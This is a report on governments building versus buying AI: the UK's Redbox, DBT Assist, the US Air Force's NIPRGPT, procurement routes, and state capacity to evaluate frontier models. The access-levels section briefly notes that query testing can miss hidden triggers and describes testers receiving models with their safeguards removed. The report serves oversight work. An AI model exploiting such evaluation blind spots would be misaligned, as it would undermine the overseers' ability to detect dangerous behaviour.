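# Building or buying AI in government, and what each does for a state's ability to evaluate AI

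## What governments build, what they buy and what they must evaluate

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to process benefit claims, translate documents, check travellers' faces at borders and draft routine correspondence. They build these systems, buy them, or combine the two approaches. In-house AI is a system that mainly public employees design, assemble and maintain, even when the model inside it comes from a company. Procured AI comes from an outside vendor under contract. Some governments have set up teams to build AI systems, such as the UK's Incubator for AI, but they also buy them.

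A few states also test the most capable general-purpose models before the public can use them. The companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the United States' Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) do the testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes CAISSI as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

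One argument for building AI in-house is that a state whose own staff build it will understand it well enough to oversee the companies at the frontier. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which parts of a system the staff build.

### The layers of an AI system

An AI system has at least five layers, and a government can build some of them and buy the rest. Computing power is the chips and data centres that train and run the model. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. The application is the software around the model, including the screen an official types into, the standing instructions sent with every question and the tool that searches a department's files. The data layer is the records the application draws on and any material used in training. Test tools are the questions with known answers, scoring programs and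 logs used to check whether the system works.

Agencies buy at several of these layers. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists models, the infrastructure they need and the systems that use their outputs. It also cites Stanford researchers' finding that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier. A public team that wants a capable model will therefore usually get one from a company, either by paying to use it or by downloading an open-weight model, which anybody can run on their own computers.

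"In-house" usually describes the application. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it*, an independent copy of part of the US federal inventory of AI systems, contains many examples. The Social Security Administration reported its Policy Assistance Tool as a mixture of contracting and in-house work, and named Microsoft and OpenAI as the vendor. The border agency CBP reported the same mixture for a mobile identity check for travellers. Its vendor entry, "NEC (algorithm only)", is one of the clearest in the inventory about which layer the vendor supplied. Idaho National Laboratory described an assistant for reactor engineers as open-source development with its own analytics centre.

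The label can also depend on which agency reports the system. CBP and the immigration enforcement agency ICE both reported Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app. CBP listed it as a purchase from NEC, while ICE listed it as partly in-house, explaining that it accesses NEC's technology through CBP and has no contract with NEC itself.

### From a bought product to a publicly trained model

Between buying everything and building everything lie a number of arrangements, which differ mainly in who holds the model.

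| Arrangement | What the public body does | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Buys licences for software such as Microsoft's Copilot and switches it on | The vendor |
| AI as a service | Pays for a continuing supply of outputs, while the vendor runs the system | The vendor |
| Commissioned system | Sets the requirements and pays a contractor to build to order | The contractor or its supplier |
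| Own application, company's model | Writes the software and sends each query to the company's model | The company |
| Own application, open-weight model | Downloads the weights and runs them on computers it owns or rents | The public body has a copy |
| Adapted open-weight model | Trains the downloaded model further on its own data | The public body has its own version |
| Publicly trained model | Trains a model from the beginning with public money and staff | The public body |

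Options lower in the table take more work and cost more, but they let officials inspect more. The largest increase in what officials can inspect comes with the move to an open-weight model. A government that has the weights can keep the same version for years, test it as often as it likes and look inside it without anyone's permission. It still lacks the training data, unless the developer has published that too.

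### How much governments build and how much they buy

Public registers give the best available counts, though these are rough. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025. Public bodies developed 43.3% of the systems in-house, external vendors developed 38.1%, and open-source development accounts for 6.1%. The remaining 12.5% fall outside those groups. Microsoft supplied 46 systems. Departments vary widely. National Defence develops all its systems in-house, while the Canada School of Public Service, which trains civil servants, uses 33 vendors.

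The newest US figures come from the 2025 inventory of federal AI "use cases", which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiled from agencies' own reports. Most of the inventory's 3,611 entries give no details of how the system was developed, but more than 1,600 do, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) breaks those down. Contractors worked on about 63% of them, alone or with agency staff, and the other 37% or so were entirely in-house. Brookings counts mixed projects as contractor work, so the American and Canadian percentages are not exactly comparable.

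In the United States, the balance between in-house development and contracting varies with the stage of the project. The two are about equally common among systems not yet in use, but contractors took part in 72% of fully deployed systems, and agency staff worked alone on the other 28%. Brookings suggests that agencies may have become better at building, so that newer projects are more often their own, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to turn them into working services. Researchers can't tell which from the inventory, because some agencies' entries have no identifier for following a project from year to year. *AI in Action*, from the federal Chief Information Officers Council, put in-house development at about 50% of the 2024 inventory, but this is of limited help because the 2025 inventory includes many more projects, and different kinds of them.

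Reporting rules can greatly affect how many AI uses an agency discloses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in a year, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed its reporting, with no major change in its use of AI (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The totals also differ between accounts. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 56 agencies and a rise of 105%, while Brookings gives 41 agencies and a rise of 69%.

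The registers probably overstate how much agencies build relative to what they buy, because of what they leave out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research, and lets agencies withhold entries from the public where disclosure law allows. It also lets them report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and generating code, which are the jobs agencies buy general chatbots to do. According to FedScoop, an OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Because the registers count systems rather than users or spending, a purchase on that scale may take up a single line, the same as a pilot that three analysts wrote for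 themselves.

Canada's register includes only 42 of more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Das and colleagues found that about a quarter of its entries do not specify their data. They also found very little information on how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures.

A more awkward gap is the lack of information about underlying models, which makes it harder to know what governments can inspect. OMB's form has fields for the vendor's name and whether the project has custom code, but none for the model. Das and colleagues list no such field for Canada either. An agency that wrote its own chat interface to a company's model and an agency that trained a small model on its own records can both truthfully answer "in-house". Some answers are odd, such as that of a US laboratory that gave its vendor as "Python", a programming language.

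### Two kinds of test with one name

Someone has to check that an AI system is fit to use, whether the government built it or bought it. Acceptance testing is how a public body finds out, before putting a system into service, whether it does the agency's task safely. For a tool that summarises medical evidence in disability claims, testers would ask whether the summaries leave out a diagnosis, whether the tool can handle poor scans, and whether caseworkers notice its mistakes.

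Pre-release evaluation, by contrast, tests what malicious users could do with a frontier model, such as plan a cyberattack, and whether its safeguards would stop them. A model could fail these tests and still write excellent medical summaries, or the reverse.

The test conditions also differ. Acceptance testers want the system exactly as staff will use it, with every filter in place. For pre-release evaluations, developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISSI was called CAISI until later in 2026). Testers can measure what the model can do with the safeguards off, and try to break through them when they are on. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

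Officials use "pre-deployment" for both acceptance testing and frontier model evaluation, because an agency deploys a system to its staff while a developer deploys a model to the world, often long before any agency buys it. OMB's April 2025 memorandum on federal AI use requires acceptance testing, which it calls "pre-deployment testing", for high-impact systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. NIST's "pre-deployment evaluations" test frontier models. In OMB's inventory, "pre-deployment" is also a project stage that covers anything still in development or acquisition. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, from the same independent project that copied the vendor entries, counts 1,479 systems at that stage.

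The same source shows that 318 of the 445 high-impact entries, or 71.5%, do not state whether pre-deployment testing took place. A reader who knows the term from the frontier debate could mistake this for a scandal about dangerous models, but it concerns agencies' checks on their own tools. A blank also does not mean that no test took place, and OMB required an answer only for systems already in full use. Even among deployed high-impact systems, however, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required risk-management information.

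### What a state needs in order to evaluate

Evaluation capacity is what a state needs to find out what an AI system does and to act on the result. It has five parts: people, access to the model, test material, computing power and authority. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list for "evaluation infrastructure", which also includes the funding and agreements that keep the rest available over time.

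Evaluators first need skilled staff, but skill may not be enough. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, AISI's own trends report records model capabilities beyond its evaluators' expertise. Test questions become much less useful once a developer has trained on them, so OMB tells agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data. NIST has gone further and grades models on exclusive data, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Computing power limits how many tests an evaluator can run, and it matters who supplies it. Adan and colleagues count a company's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them.

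One study calls this sort of dependence a control gap, as distinct from a shortage of resources. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, staff from Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and the published record doesn't show Kenya running a model. The study describes the reverse at the EU's AI Office, which ran tests that others had designed. Across twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises, evaluators who controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure never had more than partial independence.

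Authority also covers what happens after the test, and here too the two jobs differ. OMB's memorandum requires an agency to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, and the agency can do so because the state is the customer. AISI has much less power over frontier developers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that it cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release. Even with excellent staff and full access, it could therefore only advise.

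### Access levels

Developers control access more directly than any other part of evaluation capacity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels by how much of the model a tester can reach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI companies, adds an "outside-the-box" category for material outside the model.

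| Access level | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Use the public product | How the finished product behaves; safeguards may hide what the model could do without them, and any harm may already have begun |
| Black-box | Query the unreleased model, sometimes with its reasoning visible, its filters off, or in a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse | Which dangerous tasks the model can do, and whether a failure is a refusal or a real limit; no set of queries covers every input, and hidden triggers can escape notice |
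| Grey-box | See how likely the model rates each possible next word, see some internal states, train the model further on chosen data | More exact estimates of ability, and abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out |
| White-box | Read and change all internal states, retrain towards any objective | Behaviours that query tests miss entirely, and something of the mechanism behind them |
| Outside-the-box | Read training details, source code, logs and company documents | Whether the developer's account of its training and safeguards holds up |

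Charnock and colleagues treat time and information about the model as separate matters from depth of access, since a tester with deep access but only four days will find mostly obvious problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Deeper access also creates a risk for developers, because it makes a model easier to steal or its workings easier to reconstruct. They can lower that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting testers work through a controlled interface.

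Charnock and colleagues combine access and information into three grades as a shorthand for regulators. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They match these grades to the EU code's terms for appropriate access, where "best practice" oddly corresponds to the lowest grade.

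The colour names mean different things in different papers. Charnock and colleagues place helpful-only models under black-box access and retraining on chosen data under grey-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists both as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI failures after they happen, uses grey-box to mean access to the logs, instructions and records of tool use around a model, but not to its weights or training data. The paper's typical case is an organisation that runs another company's model.

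Most in-house government AI fits that last description. A public team that runs its own application on a company's model holds every log and can trace a bad answer through its own instructions and documents. An agency that buys a finished product may have to ask the vendor for the same information. But the team has no more access to the model itself than any other customer of the same service. Switching to an open-weight model would give it white-box access to that model, but not to the unreleased models that AISI and CAISI test.

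## Building in-house: what state AI units made and what became of it

When ChatGPT and its rivals appeared, many civil servants wanted to use them, but security rules often barred them from pasting government documents into a company's website. Several governments built versions that officials could use safely. Britain's Redbox and the US Air Force's NIPRGPT were two of the largest, and both have closed. Other in-house tools from the same period are still running, including some from the team that built Redbox.

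### Redbox

The Incubator for AI (i.AI) began work in late 2023 in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the British government. In January 2025 the government merged it with three other digital bodies into a new Government Digital Service (GDS), according to the UK government's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* page. GDS became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then also housed AISI, so the people building AI for officials and the people testing frontier models worked under the same department.

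Redbox, the unit's chat assistant, was named after the red cases in which ministers carry their papers. Officials could upload documents and ask it to summarise them, redraft them or answer a question. It began as a joint effort between departments. The health service lent staff, who worked mainly on making the tool give correct references for its statements, according to NHS England's *Redbox Copilot*. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) seconded a team member to 10 Downing Street to work on it, according to Coyne's *Generative AI in government* (2024).

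The early version used Anthropic's model Claude and a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software cuts documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the user's question, and sends them to the model with the question, so the model relies less on what it learned in training.

By February 2025, Redbox users could choose among OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Google's Gemini, according to *DSIT - Redbox*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's entry in Britain's public register of algorithmic tools. No outside supplier helped to build Redbox, which ran on Amazon's cloud. i.AI held one large account with each model provider, which spared departments from opening many small ones. Engineers usually released a new version more than once a week.

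Redbox existed because officials had no alternative. The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT, and departments did not have Microsoft's Copilot. Redbox was also the only product of its kind at the time that could take material marked Official Sensitive, the more sensitive part of the lowest of Britain's three classification levels.

The engineers put as little software as possible between the user and the model because they had found that detailed standing instructions helped with some tasks but produced confusing answers in too many others. This was probably a sound engineering decision, but it also made Redbox easy to replace. Most of what users valued came from three companies' models, and those companies could sell the same models to the government in their own products.

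The thin design also limited what the builders could learn about AI models. In the entry's "model performance" section, officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the tool's purpose was to give access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". The i.AI team tested the software before release, and specialists tried to break into it to find security holes. As evidence of the models' quality, the officials noted that the models came from trusted suppliers.

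Redbox had 2,000 users across the Cabinet Office, DSIT and 10 Downing Street in February 2025, and was gaining about 150 a week. It peaked at 5,330 users, according to the UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The release says work on Redbox stopped because technology companies had begun to offer secure chatbots inside the office software that officials already used, often as part of existing deals. It also cites a trial in which Copilot was estimated to save officials two weeks a year.

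It doesn't report how Redbox performed against Copilot. An i.AI evaluation team was studying the two together in early 2025, so a comparison may exist, but the published argument is about availability and price. If a department's Microsoft contract already includes a chatbot, an in-house one has to be clearly better to justify employing engineers to work on it. A thin wrapper around similar models was unlikely to be that much better.

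The unit announced the closure on 23 October 2025 in a post called "Redbox Reflections", which offered five lessons from building and closing the tool. The unit said Redbox had served more than 6,000 civil servants. In an earlier post, also on i.AI's *Insights* page, James Lowe warned that engineers can easily produce an impressive demonstration that has no users, and argued that an AI team needs a product manager to turn it into something people rely on.

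i.AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025. Five months later a minister's letter to Parliament listed Redbox among several AI pilots that DSIT had closed, as Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported. One department had by then been running its own version for well over a year.

### How a department kept its version alive

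DBT took the Redbox code in 2024 and had it running in a month, helped by joint workshops, code-sharing and the seconded employee. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the two versions then diverged as DBT's developers added features that their colleagues wanted and i.AI's version lacked, including audio input, document comparison and shared document collections for small teams.

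The staffing was more mixed than at i.AI. According to *DBT: Redbox*, the Department for Business and Trade's entry in the same public register, contractors from 6point6 (part of the consultancy Accenture) made up less than half of the development team, and the recruitment firm Hays supplied a product manager. The trial ran from December 2024 to March 2025 with about 200 people, around 50 of them active on a given day.

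DBT's software handled more of the steps than i.AI's. It classified each request as a search, a summary or a conversation, and processed each type differently. An Amazon model turned passages of text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that the software could compare them with a question. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the answers, which cited their sources, and users could open the documents to check them.

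The register entry is unusually helpful on what the builders tested. They intensively tested the retrieval step, which they had built and could change, and set a high threshold for it. The software would use a passage only if it scored at least 0.65 on a similarity measure. For the model, they quoted scores that Anthropic had published, such as 79% on a well-known set of general knowledge and reasoning questions. Those scores are weak evidence of whether Claude can summarise a trade negotiation brief, so the team had to find that out from users' feedback.

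Department for Business and Trade officials also planned to add a proper evaluation framework, and gave the example of Inspect, software that AISI wrote for testing frontier models and then released for anyone to use. This is one of the few documented connections between a department's AI builders and the state's frontier testers. The expertise would have passed from the testers to the builders, which is the reverse of what people usually expect when they argue that building AI in-house leads to better oversight.

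In early 2026 the department renamed its tool DBT Assist, because the old name had led users to expect the central government product. Its designers had also moved away from an open-ended chatbot to a menu of tools for particular jobs. Submissions Checker looks for weak arguments and thin evidence in papers going to ministers, while InvestLens pulls information about companies from internal databases. A planner for trade negotiations was in development. Dennen and Chernbumroong concluded that the most valuable government applications aren't the most general ones. They helped to build the product, so they were partly arguing for their own work, but their department kept paying for it.

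DBT Assist has also outlasted its department, which the government replaced in July 2026 with the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Apolitical's *DBT Assist*, a profile on a website for public servants, describes the suite as belonging to the new department.

DBT was well placed to compare building with buying because it had both kinds of tool on trial. According to Thomas (2025), in *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*, it handed out a sample of Copilot licences between October and December 2024, and the same evaluation team studied Copilot and Redbox. For Redbox, the evaluators surveyed staff before and after, asked them to keep a diary for a week, and interviewed some of them. The new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the results as *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) on 28 September 2026, eighteen months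 after the trial ended. Managers inside the department may have seen the findings much earlier, but other departments deciding in 2025 whether to keep an in-house chatbot had no published version to consult.

### NIPRGPT

The US Air Force worked on a far larger scale. In June 2024 it launched NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work. Staff could use it for correspondence, background papers and code, at no cost to their unit.

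The Air Force Research Laboratory presented it from the beginning as an "experimental bridge". Commercial products were still going through the Pentagon's security checks, and the laboratory wanted staff to gain experience in the meantime. It also expected to learn things that would help the Air Force buy well later, such as how much computing power a chatbot needs and what to ask vendors. The Air Force had always expected commercial tools to follow, so the closure doesn't show that the experiment failed.

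How far NIPRGPT counts as in-house is debatable. At launch, the laboratory described it as part of Dark Saber, a platform on which Air Force and Space Force members develop their own software. By December 2025, an Air Force spokesperson was describing it to reporters as commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory. Its closing date also coincided with the end of a contract. Contractors evidently did a substantial share of the work, though the exact share is not in the public accounts.

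NIPRGPT's models also came from outside. They were customised versions of publicly available models, and the Air Force never disclosed which ones. They reportedly included Gemini and Claude, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

More than 80,000 people tried the chatbot in its first three months. By the end, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it, more than a hundred times as many as Redbox reached. The 700,000 includes everyone who used the chatbot at any point during its development and pilot phase, so it doesn't measure how many came to depend on it.

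Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was spending time and money on NIPRGPT when they already sold similar tools. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data handling. Three months later, the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) stated that the tool had a formal authority to operate and a security level that allowed it to hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Users could not enter classified material, personal data, health records or anything under export control. According to the FAQ, a certified Defense Department "red team", which attacks a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the infrastructure and the models.

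One branch of the armed forces had approved the tool and another had refused to allow it. Other public bodies won't necessarily trust an in-house system, even if they belong to the same department. The Air Force also treated the details of NIPRGPT's architecture and defences as controlled information, which would have made it harder for outsiders to judge the dispute.

The Air Force had intended to close NIPRGPT in 2026. On 9 December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its whole workforce commercial AI tools, and the Air Force told users that NIPRGPT would shut on 31 December. DefenseScoop obtained the memo and reported it in *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Users had three weeks to move their work before their chat histories and workspaces disappeared, and uploaded files would not transfer to the new platform automatically.

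The Air Force supplied no export tool. Its memo advised users to export or recreate any critical material that existed only in NIPRGPT and store it in an official repository. Finished memos and slides should already have been in those repositories, so users probably lost mainly half-finished drafts, collections of reference documents, and instructions they had refined over months. The Air Force controlled the closing date and could have built an export tool first, yet its users suffered the kind of loss people usually worry about when a vendor withdraws a product.

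### Other countries' choices

France, Singapore, Japan and Switzerland have also built AI with public staff, but they made different decisions about the model.

France's state digital directorate, DINUM, built its assistant, Albert, on open-weight models. In 2024 it tried Albert with advisers at France Services, the local counters where people get help with taxes, pensions and benefits. It also offered models through Albert API, a programming interface that lets other public teams use them in their own software. A shared service like this can be useful even if a particular chatbot doesn't last, because other tools can use it. In May 2026 Britain's i.AI published an account of two days with France's "IA dans l'État" (AI in the State) team, its second such exchange.

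In Singapore, Open Government Products, a team of public-sector engineers that began inside the technology agency GovTech, made a chat assistant called Pair for public officers. GovTech itself made AIBots, which lets officers who can't program create chatbots that answer from their own agency's documents. With AIBots, the people who know the work build the specialised tools, whereas at DBT a central team builds each one.

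Japan's Digital Agency opened a platform called Gennai to its staff in May 2025. Gennai combines general chat with applications for specific government tasks, such as legal research. In October 2025 the agency announced that it would work with OpenAI to offer the company's models through the platform. Like Redbox, Gennai offers a choice of several models, but it included specialised applications early on.

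Switzerland went furthest by training its own language model from scratch. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the model, Apertus, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights and the training code, and documented the training data so that others could reconstruct it.

Apertus is the only one of these projects in which public employees chose the training data, ran the training and can explain what went into the model. That knowledge, which none of the chat tools required, is closer to what a state would need to question a frontier developer about how it trains its models. But Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so its builders have probably had little chance to study the dangerous abilities that frontier testers look for. A Swiss ministry that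 wanted to use Apertus would also have to supply the other layers itself.

### Which tools lasted

Both large general-purpose chatbots lost to commercial products within about two years. More specialised tools have a mixed record, as the British cases show.

| Tool | Its job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Redbox | General chat and work on documents | i.AI retired the code in December 2025 |
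| Parlex | Searching and analysing parliamentary debates | Closed by May 2026 |
| Caddy | Helping advisers at the charity Citizens Advice | Closed by May 2026 |
| Medguard | Supporting pharmacists | Closed by May 2026 |
| DBT Assist | Checking ministerial papers, searching company data | In use at the successor department |
| Consult | Sorting responses to public consultations | Used in 38 consultations by 10 departments; wider access planned from 2027 |
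| Extract | Turning old planning documents into digital records | Open to every local planning authority in England since May 2026 |
| GOV.UK Chat | Answering the public's questions about government services | Available in the government's mobile app |
| GCS Assist | Helping government communications staff | In more than 200 organisations by May 2025 |
| Justice Transcribe | Taking notes of probation meetings | Used for over 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 |

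Parlex, Caddy and Medguard were all closed even though they were specialised tools. Parlex closed about six months after a pilot in November 2025. The minister, Ian Murray, wrote that newer and widely available platforms had overtaken several of the closed tools, without identifying which. A general chatbot that can search the web and read long documents could plausibly do much of Parlex's job, since parliamentary debates are public. It would probably need further work to replace a tool for pharmacists.

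The tools closed partly because of competition, but also because Murray's department wanted to move people to what it called its most urgent task, replacing old computer systems. It kept the tools that it thought would affect the public most. Global Government Forum reports that the teams from the closed pilots were to work on problems in areas like social housing and education. A tool can therefore be closed even when it is useful, because ministers think its engineers are needed more elsewhere.

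Handling sensitive data didn't keep in-house tools in use for long either. Security was the original reason for building both Redbox and NIPRGPT, but it stopped being an advantage once vendors had met the same requirements. GenAI.mil can hold controlled unclassified information, as NIPRGPT could. DBT Assist handles Official Sensitive papers, but Redbox did too and was still discontinued.

The surviving tools tend to be built around government procedures or records. Consult follows the steps officials take to analyse a public consultation, and Extract produces records in the form planning authorities need. InvestLens depends on databases inside one department. A vendor could build any of these, but it would have to learn the procedure first and might find few other customers.

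Justice Transcribe fits this explanation less well, since companies sell plenty of meeting transcription software. Civil Service World's *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* reports that it has saved more than 25,000 hours of staff time, or about ten minutes a meeting. Probation interviews are sensitive, and the justice ministry manages the system itself. The system also has many users who do the same task many times a day, which makes the benefit easy to see.

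Who owns a tool may matter as much as what it does. The Government Communication Service developed GCS Assist for its own profession, and Civil Service World reports the view that the tool works because an existing team with a range of skills built it. It had reached 70% adoption by May 2025, according to *The People Factor*, a UK government guide to introducing AI tools. DBT Assist likewise belongs to the department that uses it. Redbox came from i.AI, a central unit whose job was to test ideas and then move on, so no department had to give up a tool of its own when i.AI stopped work on it.

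This evidence covers about a dozen tools, nearly all British, and comes mostly from the organisations that built them. Several of the surviving tools are less than two years old. Commercial products are improving quickly at transcription and document analysis, and could still replace some of these tools, as happened with Redbox.

A tool that survives may still need people to check its work. The UK government wrote in its roadmap for digital services that early tests of Extract suggested it could do in under a minute a job that takes a person one to two hours. When i.AI evaluated Extract with more than 30 planning authorities and over 400 records, it found that people still had to check and correct the results. It estimated that Extract would cut the total time by about half, a large saving, but much less than the early figure implied.

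Even the successful tools depend on companies for their models. Consult, Parlex and Lex (a tool for working with legislation) were built on OpenAI's GPT, according to *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a 2025 news article preserved by News Sniffer. This information came from a freedom of information request by Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained. "Humphrey" is the government's name for the suite that contained these tools and Redbox. A department that keeps an in-house tool running for years will have to deal with model providers throughout, including when a provider withdraws an old model and the department has to change the software around it.

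### What was left when a tool closed

The effort put into a tool need not be wasted when it closes, if its people, code and tests can be used elsewhere. The government made good use of Redbox's engineers, who went on to build other tools in the Humphrey suite and shared what they knew with the makers of GOV.UK Chat. That chatbot began as an experiment with 1,000 invited users. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that two further public pilots drew more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions over the 18 months to March 2026. The chatbot is now in the GOV.UK app, according to the UK government's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*. Redbox's most widely used legacy may therefore be a service for the public.

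DBT also kept developing the code. i.AI had published it as open source, so DBT could copy it and continue without permission when the original team stopped. But DBT had been working on its version since 2024, with help from the original developers. A department that downloaded the code after December 2025 would have to maintain it without their help.

Test material is the hardest of the three to trace. The most useful kind would be a collection of real requests from officials, with examples of good and bad answers. A department could put the same requests to Copilot, or to a vendor's next product, and see whether the replacement answered them as well. An in-house tool is a good way to collect these requests, since the government decides what to log.

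i.AI and DBT recorded very different amounts. Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days, and not even administrators could read it. Users could rate each answer from one to five stars, and the developers reviewed the ratings and responses every month, so they did learn something about quality. But the design left no lasting archive of officials' requests. DBT kept a copy of every interaction in a secure store, where approved data scientists and evaluators could study them alongside users' reports of errors.

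Each choice had a drawback. Officials may ask franker questions if they know that nobody will read them, and DBT acknowledges in its register entry that a person's questions over time could reveal who they are. But DBT's archive is far more valuable to a government that wants to test the next product. The published records don't show that anyone has yet turned it into a standard test for commercial tools.

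The Air Force had the most usage records of any unit, because NIPRGPT logged and audited every interaction and hundreds of thousands of people used it. A spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the lessons had shaped requirements, safeguards and governance for the Pentagon's later work on generative AI. Neither that magazine nor DefenseScoop reports where the developers went, or whether the people running GenAI.mil received the red team's tests. When the Air Force announced NIPRGPT's closure, it was still working out what to do with the data users had left in it.

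## Buying from vendors: the routes and what the buyer gets to see

When NIPRGPT closed, its users moved to commercial chatbots that the Pentagon buys for its whole workforce. Agencies buy AI under several kinds of agreement, and the kind they choose affects how soon staff get a tool and how much the vendor has to reveal about it.

### Five ways AI reaches an agency

An agency with an unusual need can award a new contract. Officials describe the job, invite bids and choose a vendor. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) considered what companies already sold, then awarded a new contract to develop software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. A new contract lets the agency write its own conditions on testing, data and performance. But VA leaders told GAO that such contracts can take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying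 innovation.

A framework agreement is quicker. A central purchasing body negotiates prices and terms with many vendors in advance, and agencies then place orders. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, runs a very large one that covers office furniture, medical equipment and now AI. But agencies have less say over the terms. The disaster agency FEMA ordered a planning tool this way to meet its deadlines, and could not require the vendor to test it after the award.

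Some US agencies can also sign "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing regulations. These suit research and prototypes, and they attract companies that don't want to adopt the government's accounting rules or risk their intellectual property. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Air Force used a different flexible arrangement for NIPRGPT, through a non-profit intermediary, the Wright Brothers Institute.

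Because of the exemption, these agreements leave out many of the protections that ordinary contracts contain by default, and officials have to decide which ones to add back. GAO had already found that the agreements carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. OMB advises agencies that they may need more transparency than usual when a system will support decisions about people's rights or safety.

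Agencies can also acquire AI without deciding to buy it, when a vendor adds it to software they already have. GSA bought a program for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Agencies get new features quickly this way, but their contracts may contain no terms about AI. GAO warns that they may then face unexpected costs, or "model drift", in which a system becomes less reliable over time. *Ways to buy AI*, Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public purchasing teams, lists free pilots, grants and academic partnerships as other ways AI enters government without a deliberate purchase.

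Finally, a government can sign a memorandum of understanding with a developer, as Britain has done several times. The memorandum sets out what the two sides hope to do together, but it usually doesn't oblige either to buy or sell anything.

Officials often can't choose freely among these routes. Purchasing teams have repeatedly told the Open Contracting Partnership that they don't feel they have a say. The organisation hears most often about governments buying finished products, increasingly through central purchasing bodies, which leaves an agency's own purchasing staff with a smaller role. In the US, executive orders in March and April 2025 also directed agencies to prefer commercial products and to move more of their purchasing to the General Services Administration (GSA).

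### What GAO found in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 review is the most detailed public account of how these routes work in practice. Its auditors studied 13 AI purchases: four at the Defense Department, four at Homeland Security, three at VA and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, and interviewed the officials responsible as well as senior staff at the Commerce Department.

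The auditors chose the 13 systems for variety. They included face recognition at airports, software that detects seizures in hospital patients, and a system that picks out possible military targets. The sample therefore can't show how common a problem is across the government. These purchases are also uncertain, since at least four of the 13 systems have closed: NIPRGPT, two FEMA tools, and VA's suicide-prevention system, which never went into full use.

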